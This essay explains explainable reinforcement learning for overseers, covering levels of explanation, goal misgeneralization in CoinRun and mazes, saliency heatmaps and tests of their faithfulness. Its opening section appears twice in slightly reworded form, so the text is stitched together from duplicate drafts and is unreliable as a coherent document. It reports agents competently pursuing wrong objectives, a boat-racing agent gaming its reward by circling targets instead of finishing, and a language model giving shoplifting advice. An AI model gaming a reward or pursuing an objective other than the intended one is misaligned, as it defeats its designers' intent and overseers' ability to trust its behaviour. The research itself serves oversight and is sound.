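# At what level of abstraction should an agent's decisions be explained?

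## What are the levels of explanation, and what is a misaligned objective?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the decisions of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or lands a simulated spacecraft. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the network's numerical parameters. An explanation therefore restates the decision in other terms, such as the part of the screen the network responded to, an approaching enemy, or the reward the agent expects. These explanations are at different levels of abstraction.

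The choice of level matters most to an overseer, a person or system that must judge whether an agent is pursuing the objective its designers intended. Agents sometimes learn to pursue a different objective, and do so skilfully. Many explanation methods are available to an overseer, but researchers agree on little about them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify them.

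### Policy, reward, return and Q-value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the environment, or a partial view of it, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, which adds up all later rewards and counts delayed ones for less:

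$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 loses about a tenth of its value if it comes 100 steps later.

A Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. At the edge of a pit, jumping might have a Q-value of 9 and continuing to walk a Q-value of 0. These values are enough to choose between the two actions, but because each is a single number, they don't show where the expected reward would come from.

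### One jump, five explanations

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers use to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar game levels. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives only the pixels on the screen. Suppose it comes to a pit, jumps, and runs on to the right. The table gives an invented explanation of that jump at each of the five levels of explanation.

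| Level | What the explanation is stated in | The jump, explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Regions of the image that most change the output when altered, drawn as a heatmap (a saliency map) | The dark patch just ahead of the character had the largest effect. |
| Objects | Things in the scene and their relations | A pit lies one step ahead, with solid ground beyond it. |
| Concepts | Human-understandable properties that the network represents internally | The network represents "danger ahead", which made jumping more likely. |
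| Reward components | Named parts of the expected reward | Jumping costs a little energy and gains a lot in survival. |
| Subgoals | Intermediate states on the way to the objective | The agent is crossing the pit to get to the right-hand end. |

The row on reward components requires a modified game, because CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a designer who wants explanations based on reward components normally has to split the reward into parts before training.

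Pixels, objects and concepts broadly describe what the agent takes in, while reward components and subgoals describe what its action is for. The division is rough, because a network could also represent a goal as a concept. The harder problem is that jumping is the right move both for an agent that is after the coin and for one that is only trying to reach the right-hand wall. The heatmap and the description of the pit could be the same for both agents, and so could the subgoal "get across" if the explanation stopped there.

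### The coin that moved

Both kinds of agent are real possibilities. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

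The score alone is a poor guide to what happened, because a character running right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would still pick it up. Their agents picked it up somewhat more often than that, so the result does not rule out a weak attraction to the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that moved right, switching at random between running, jumping and ducking, got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their results are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points plausibly reflects skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand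 wall with the coin visible behind it. An overseer who saw only the 59% figure would probably think the agent was mediocre at collecting coins, when it was fairly good at getting to the right.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran what is to my mind the cleaner test.

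## What are the levels of explanation, and what is a misaligned objective?

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to make the decisions of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a trained system that chooses actions one after another in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or lands a simulated spacecraft. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading the network's many numerical parameters. An explanation therefore restates the decision in other terms, which can be at different levels of abstraction. It may point to the part of the screen that the network responded to, an approaching enemy, or the reward that the agent expects.

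The choice of level matters most to an overseer, a person or system that must judge whether an agent is pursuing the objective its designers intended. Agents sometimes learn to skilfully pursue a different one. There are many explanation methods but little agreement about them. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify them.

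### Policy, reward, return and Q-value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the environment, or a partial view of it, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, which adds up all later rewards and counts delayed ones for less:

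$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, a reward is worth about a tenth less if it comes 100 steps later.

A Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. At the edge of a pit, jumping might have a Q-value of 9, while walking forward might have a Q-value of 0. The agent can use these values to choose between the two actions, but a Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show where the expected reward would come from.

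### One jump, five explanations

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers use to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar game levels. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives only the pixels on the screen. Suppose it comes to a pit, jumps, and runs on to the right. The table gives an invented explanation of that jump at each of the five levels of explanation.

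| Level | What the explanation is stated in | The jump, explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Regions of the image that most change the output when altered, drawn as a heatmap (a saliency map) | The dark patch just ahead of the character had the largest effect. |
| Objects | Things in the scene and their relations | A pit lies one step ahead, with solid ground beyond it. |
| Concepts | Human-understandable properties that the network represents internally | The network represents "danger ahead", which made jumping more likely. |
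| Reward components | Named parts of the expected reward | Jumping costs a little energy and gains a lot in survival. |
| Subgoals | Intermediate states on the way to the objective | The agent is crossing the pit to get to the right-hand end. |

The row on reward components applies only to a modified game, since CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who wants explanations of this kind has to split the reward into parts before training.

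Broadly, pixels, objects and concepts describe what the agent takes in, while reward components and subgoals describe what its action is for. The division is rough, because a network could represent a goal as a concept too. A harder problem is that the same explanation could fit agents with different goals. Jumping is the right move both for an agent that is after the coin and for one that is only heading for the right-hand wall. The heatmap and the description of the pit could be the same for both agents, and so could the subgoal "get across", if the explanation stopped there.

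### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random accessible places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

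The score alone does not reliably show whether an agent was seeking the coin, because a character running right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would still pick it up. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the comparison does not rule out a weak attraction to it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline, which switched at random between three ways of moving right, got it in 55.50%. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.) Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points plausibly reflects skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent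 jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. An overseer who saw only the 59% figure would probably conclude that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins, when it was competent at getting to the right.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. They did this in a replication with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs and 1,000 episodes. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to the environment or to the network's internal state that tests an explanation. If the agent had been going for the coin, hiding it should have lowered the reward, but the agent earned nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible.

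The fault was easy to prevent once known. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was placed. But both remedies require the designer to have recognized that the coin's position might vary.

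We can know that an agent's objective is wrong without knowing what it is. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the behaviour so far. Langosco and colleagues tested the two by making the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it reached the wall. This favours "move right" as the policy's objective, although the value estimates learned alongside the policy behaved differently.

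Agents in the other environments learned different wrong objectives. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game that rewarded opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key, including keys they didn't need. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

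### What it means to pursue the wrong objective

Goal misgeneralization is the name for this failure: competent pursuit of the wrong objective in new situations by an agent that earned high reward in training. Langosco and colleagues give it a formal definition, which compares two accounts of an agent's path τ through the environment. On one account the path comes from something pursuing a reward function; on the other it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. The agent account averages over possible reward functions *R*, each with a prior weight η(*R*):

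$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The device account, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, does the same over fixed rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they met one memorised route got 0.07. Correct paths to the goal's new location also got 0.9999, so the comparison detects only that the policy is pursuing something, and the low reward is needed to show that it is the wrong thing. The researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

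Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. "Objective" then describes behaviour, so failing to find a goal inside the network would not show that the agent has no objective.

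Describing an agent as pursuing an objective may not be useful outside the situations it trained in, because its behaviour there might be erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in unseen pairs 89.73% of the time, so these agents had something like stable preferences, at least in simple mazes. Those preferences were still partly shaped by objects from an earlier stage of training. Shape generally affected the agents' choices more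 than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, which suggests caution in predicting which feature an agent will pursue.

### Four faults that can look alike

An agent that does badly may have any of four faults, two of which concern ability. One is misperception, where the network misreads the scene. The other is incompetence, where it reads the scene correctly but lacks the skill to act on it, like a policy that has memorised one route and cannot navigate anywhere else. Shah and colleagues produced a failure of ability in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that is stuck because it misreads the scene behaves much like one that never learned to navigate, and an explanation of what the network perceives is a natural way to tell them apart.

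A badly specified reward is a fault in what the designers wrote down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize points did so by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race, and it scored about 20% above human players.

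In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns the wrong objective even though the reward is correct. The sphere-visiting agent is also an example of this. It had trained alongside a bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than a random policy. Its navigation was excellent throughout. A wrong objective can be more dangerous than incompetence because the agent applies all its skills to the wrong end.

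Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward while misbehaving, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on its reward. Designers can fix the first problem by rewriting the reward, but in the second the reward is already correct, so they have to change the situations the agent trains in. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, automate this by seeking out training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. They report that this reduces goal misgeneralization but does not eliminate it.

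In practice, this distinction can be hard to make. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. It may have learned the objective "be informative" from feedback that was sound but seldom covered harmful requests, or its raters, who were instructed to put helpfulness first, may have actually preferred such advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

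### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses a distinction that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew in 2020 between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, "It jumped the pit to get to the coin" is a highly plausible account of a CoinRun agent in training, but it is false for the agents described above.

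Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A useful test must make it possible for the explanation to fail, as the invisible coin does.

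The timing of an explanation also matters. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method that analyses the agent after training. Milani and colleagues are wary of post-hoc systems that learn from human examples to put an agent's actions into words, because the words reflect how a person would justify the actions. Another post-hoc method trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent. The model learns only from situations the agent has met, so it may imitate the agent poorly in new ones. This is an awkward limitation for an overseer, because a wrong objective becomes visible in new situations.

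An intrinsic explanation is part of the agent. If the policy is a small decision tree, anyone can read the rule that produced an action, so the explanation matches what the agent does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes such an agent in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed, before any further testing, that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava around it, the agent got stuck. The case study calls this goal misgeneralization, although getting stuck is closer to what Langosco and colleagues would call a capability failure. A policy large enough for a harder task may be too large for anyone to read.

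### Where the idea of levels comes from

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of sorting a list of names, which could be implemented by a program on a laptop or a person shuffling index cards. The five levels in the table do not match Marr's three exactly. A heatmap and a list of objects both concern how the agent processes its input, while a claim about the agent's objective belongs at the computational level.

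In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever its inner workings. Shah and colleagues cite the book as the inspiration for their definition of a goal. Dennett's strategy gives us a reason to talk about a system's objectives when doing so predicts its behaviour well. In CoinRun, "it is trying to get to the right" predicts the agent's path better than "it is trying to get the coin".

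Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) set out a programme for explaining AI systems at different levels in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations*. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, a companion survey by Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), applies the scheme to agents. Zero-order explanations describe the agent's reaction to its input and attribute no intention. First-order explanations give the agent's current goal. The levels above these refer to other actors' intentions and then to cultural expectations, and the highest explains how the system produced its own explanation. The survey places most existing research at the zero-order level.

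The survey also holds that when an agent has a single preset goal, there is no need to explain that its actions serve that goal, because users often know the goal already or can infer it by watching the agent. This assumes that the agent is pursuing its preset goal, but the CoinRun agents had a single preset goal and were not pursuing it.

### Three positions on the right level

Dazeley and colleagues argue for higher-level explanations because low-level ones rarely give insight into an agent's "beliefs and motivations", which people need in order to accept its decisions. An overseer who is worried about the agent's objective has a stronger reason than acceptance to want higher-level explanations, because an explanation that never mentions objectives seems to be about the wrong thing.

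The argument for explaining decisions at a low level is that abstraction discards information. Milani and colleagues observe that summaries of long-term behaviour must leave out detail, while a policy that is readable in itself keeps everything that goes into the choice of action. High-level explanations also leave people more room to read a story into the behaviour, such as "the agent is trying to reach the coin". But low-level methods can have the same problem. Milani and colleagues complain that researchers often make up an explanation after looking at a saliency map, so their conclusion may be a guess even if the map is accurate.

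Others would say that the right level depends on the question. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses birds as an example. Aerodynamics and lift explain why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it, and neither answer replaces the other. Saulières similarly organises the survey literature, beginning with whether the user wants to understand a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. This is the easiest position to accept, but matching the level to the question is only a small part of explaining a decision. An engineer who wants to know why the character keeps falling into pits can reasonably start with pixels or objects. An overseer who wants to know where the character is heading is asking about its objective, but an explanation phrased in terms of objectives is not necessarily true.

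## What can a heatmap over pixels reveal?

A heatmap, or saliency map, takes less work to design than the other four kinds of explanation, because the designer doesn't have to list the objects in the scene, name concepts or split the reward. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced one widely used method and applied it to agents trained on Atari console games.

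### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. An Atari agent's network turns the picture on the screen into one number per action, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities of taking each action. To measure how much one spot on the screen matters, Greydanus and colleagues:

1. run the network on the current frame and record the logits;
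2. blur a small round patch centred on the spot, leave the rest of the frame sharp, and run the network again;
3. take half the squared change in the logits, added up over all the actions.

They repeat this across the frame and colour each spot by its score. In symbols, the saliency of the spot (*i*, *j*) at time *t* is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

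where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around the spot, and $\pi_u$ gives the logits. Suppose the logits for left, stay and right are 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0 and 2. The saliency there is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a patch of empty background changes nothing, its saliency is 0.

In practice, the researchers blur the image at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 × 80 image, and enlarge the resulting heatmap. They prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colour, while a blur mostly removes information about where things are. Their agents also estimate future reward, and a second heatmap shows which patches change that estimate when blurred.

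Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients are quick to compute, but these tiny changes may not correspond to anything that could appear on the screen.

### Keeping only what bears on the chosen move

The squared change counts every action, including those the agent was never going to take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's position worse whatever the move. They also mark a black pawn whose removal only makes a different move more attractive.

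Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to remove both kinds of false mark. It starts from the Q-values and converts them into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â in state *s* is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

SARFA then alters one feature, for example by taking a piece off the board, to get a new state *s′*. The drop in the chosen action's share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). Removing the white queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so the shares hardly change and Δp is close to 0.

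The pawn requires a second step. SARFA works out shares for the other actions alone, before and after the change, and measures how far the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when they are identical. It converts this into a similarity score *K* between 0 and 1 and combines the two quantities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

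If removing a piece lowers the chosen move's share by 0.5 and leaves the relative shares of the alternatives unchanged, then K = 1 and S is about 0.67. If the removal also changes those relative shares enough that $D_{KL}$ = 9, then K = 0.1 and S is about 0.17.

Puri and colleagues checked the maps against pieces that three strong players marked as important in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than the older methods' maps did, and also helped people solve puzzles. But this is mainly evidence that the maps are plausible. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that agreement with human experts doesn't measure how well a map reflects the agent's own reasoning.

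### Agents that read the answer off the screen

The best case for heatmaps is an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues planted the wrong cue. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, coded to show the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make. They then trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. Both kinds of agent played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the heatmaps clearly showed that the agents with useful hints depended heavily on the hint pixels, unlike the control agents.

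The researchers also tried this on 31 students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with heatmaps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent using the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
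| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

That is a rise from 11 students to 18, which is encouraging but small, and some of it could come from seeing the videos twice. With the heatmaps, 67.7% also correctly named the hint pixels as the hint-using agent's main source of information. But the experiment tests for a wrong source of information, which is not quite the same as a wrong objective.

Heatmaps have also revealed wrong cues that nobody planted. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding forward movement. Heatmaps made with the blurring method highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, and background objects such as clouds. They then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. When they blacked out the scoreboard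 during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. I find this more persuasive than the hint pixels, because the heatmap suggested a fault and two experiments confirmed it.

Heatmaps sometimes help researchers find a fault in the reward. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the heatmaps showed that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the reward, where they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The heatmaps contained no information about the reward, so a person had to make that connection.

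### Forty-six claims and three tests

Most published interpretations of heatmaps have not been followed up with experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, from 11 papers, that were based on saliency heatmaps. Forty of the claims gave a reason for what the agent did. Only three were followed up with further experiments, one of which just collected more heatmaps. Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

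Atrey and colleagues then tested three such readings of their own agents, using versions of the games whose state they could change directly. The first concerned Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out many bricks. The tunnel lights up on the heatmap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the pattern still failed to carry over. The agent may well aim at a tunnel where it usually digs one, but the heatmap doesn't support the claim that it aims at tunnels in general.

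Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the heatmap as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent had memorised a route and was using the score to track its progress. The researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. Yet the score's brightness on the map changed over time in nearly the same way as before. For all three types of map, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in brightness, with correlations from about −0.10 to 0.29.

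Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining, and I think the Amidar result supports both claims. The heatmap correctly highlighted the score as important, since altering the score made the agent play worse. But it showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

### Why a blur is not a change in the game

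Part of the difficulty is that a blur changes the picture but not the state of the game. An Atari game keeps a hidden state, which includes the position and speed of the ball, and draws a picture from it. The network chooses an action from that picture. When the picture is blurred, the network receives an image that the game could never have drawn. Atrey and colleagues note that the network's output may not mean much for such an image.

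Blurring the ball shows how the output changes when the ball's position is less clear, but not what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else, which is what most people want to know. To find that out, someone has to move the ball in the game and have the program render a new frame, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin in CoinRun.

A heatmap also covers just one decision, whereas an agent's objective usually becomes visible over many. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, makes the related criticism that earlier methods do not measure how an input contributes, through later states and actions, to the success of the task. Measuring this requires altering the inputs while the robot is working and tracking what happens.

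### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

A heatmap could also fail in a more basic way, by reflecting the picture and not the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran them on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them. A faithful heatmap should change a great deal in both tests.

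Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the network's later layers, passed the tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even as the network lost everything it had learned. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without training. They can still look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to respond to a bird's outline.

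Huber and colleagues ran the first test on agents, comparing five perturbation methods across four Atari games. Most methods depended on the learned parameters, as they should. But the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, largely fixed the problem. This result supports the objection that led to SARFA.

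But a map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore started from a fully obscured screen and uncovered pixels in order of saliency, to see how quickly the agent's original preference came back. SARFA did best in three of the four games when black covered the screen. When random noise covered it, random maps slightly outperformed every method in two games. Adjusting SARFA to use noise improved its results on the noise-covered screen, but then it did little better than random maps on the black one. So the ranking of methods depends partly on how the tester hides the pixels. In 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* still listed this choice and the size of the patches among the weaknesses of such tests, in a case study on breast scans.

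SARFA's narrow focus also has a drawback, because SARFA discards whatever affects all actions equally. The game score, for example, is a good guide to how well the game is going but may not favour one action over another. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected marked the score, whereas all the other methods regularly marked it. An overseer looking for an agent that depends on the scoreboard would probably do better with one of the cruder methods, either alone or alongside SARFA.

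### When nobody knows what the wrong cue is

In the hint-pixel experiment, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but an overseer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with image classifiers deliberately trained to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The heatmaps marked the tag when the researchers knew about it and tested images that contained it. Without such images, the heatmaps gave no reliable warning that the classifier was faulty. They were poor at revealing the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. They also marked the tag for classifiers that did not rely on it.

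The same researchers asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use. People given heatmaps did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, with or without a warning about possible false cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view, that some explanations can expose unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this.

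Agents may be a somewhat easier case than classifiers, because a timer or scoreboard is on the screen in nearly every frame, so the overseer doesn't have to find the right image first. False alarms are still a problem. The best protection is to change the suspicious feature and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its method. The method adds up the saliency within each object, averages it over a fixed set of frames, and tracks each object's share during training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, came to place about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. For agents trained with A2C and PPO, the share was about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores fell almost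 to nothing, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

In this case the heatmaps revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores, at least for QR-DQN, which scored about as well as A2C and PPO. But the heatmaps showed only that the bricks mattered, and it took the recolouring to show that a cosmetic change to them would ruin the agent's play.

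Recent work has found similar problems in robots. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the attention maps of several large robot models often fall on distracting objects or the background instead of the object the robot is supposed to handle. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covered up parts of the scene and measured how often robots still succeeded. Hiding the background lowered the average success of every model tested, and OpenVLA did worse when the robot itself was hidden than when the target object was. An engineer would want to know this before moving the robot to another room, but it doesn't show that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

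### Cues with their own place on the screen

The hint pixels and the Sonic timer were easy to recognise because each had its own place on the screen, and a competent player has no good reason to depend on either. An overseer who sees a bright patch over a clock can be suspicious without understanding the agent's strategy.

A heatmap is much less helpful when a network responds to the right thing but uses it wrongly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and covering it. The network received pictures from before and after each move. A gradient heatmap showed that it responded almost entirely to the second picture, even though the correct rule needs the first to establish where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned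 to predict a reward whenever no goal was visible, which is usually the case when the agent is standing on it.

They confirmed the guess with images they made by hand. With no goal anywhere in the grid, the network predicted a reward close to 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it predicted about 0. The heatmap had provided a valuable clue, but a correct reward predictor would also respond to the goal square, so marking that square could not reveal that this network predicted a high reward when no goal was visible. Agents trained on this faulty reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that if something in the environment could remove the goals, the faulty reward would encourage an agent to use it.

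Relations between objects are also hard to show on a heatmap, because a distance or a speed has no pixels of its own. In their third test, Atrey and colleagues checked the impression that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the heatmap as they approach the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. Adding up saliency by object doesn't solve this, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method may obscure distances and velocities. The problem also arises in Pong, where an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a shortcut that *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes as undetectable in the training environment.

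A heatmap is even harder to interpret for the coin in CoinRun. In a training level, a patch blurred over the coin could easily cover part of the wall beside it, so a bright spot there could come from an agent pursuing the coin or from one only heading right. A bright spot over the coin alone would be better evidence, but it could not show whether the agent was treating the coin as its goal or as a sign that the level was about to end. If the heatmap stayed dim over the coin across many frames, that would be a good reason to move the coin and watch where the agent went.

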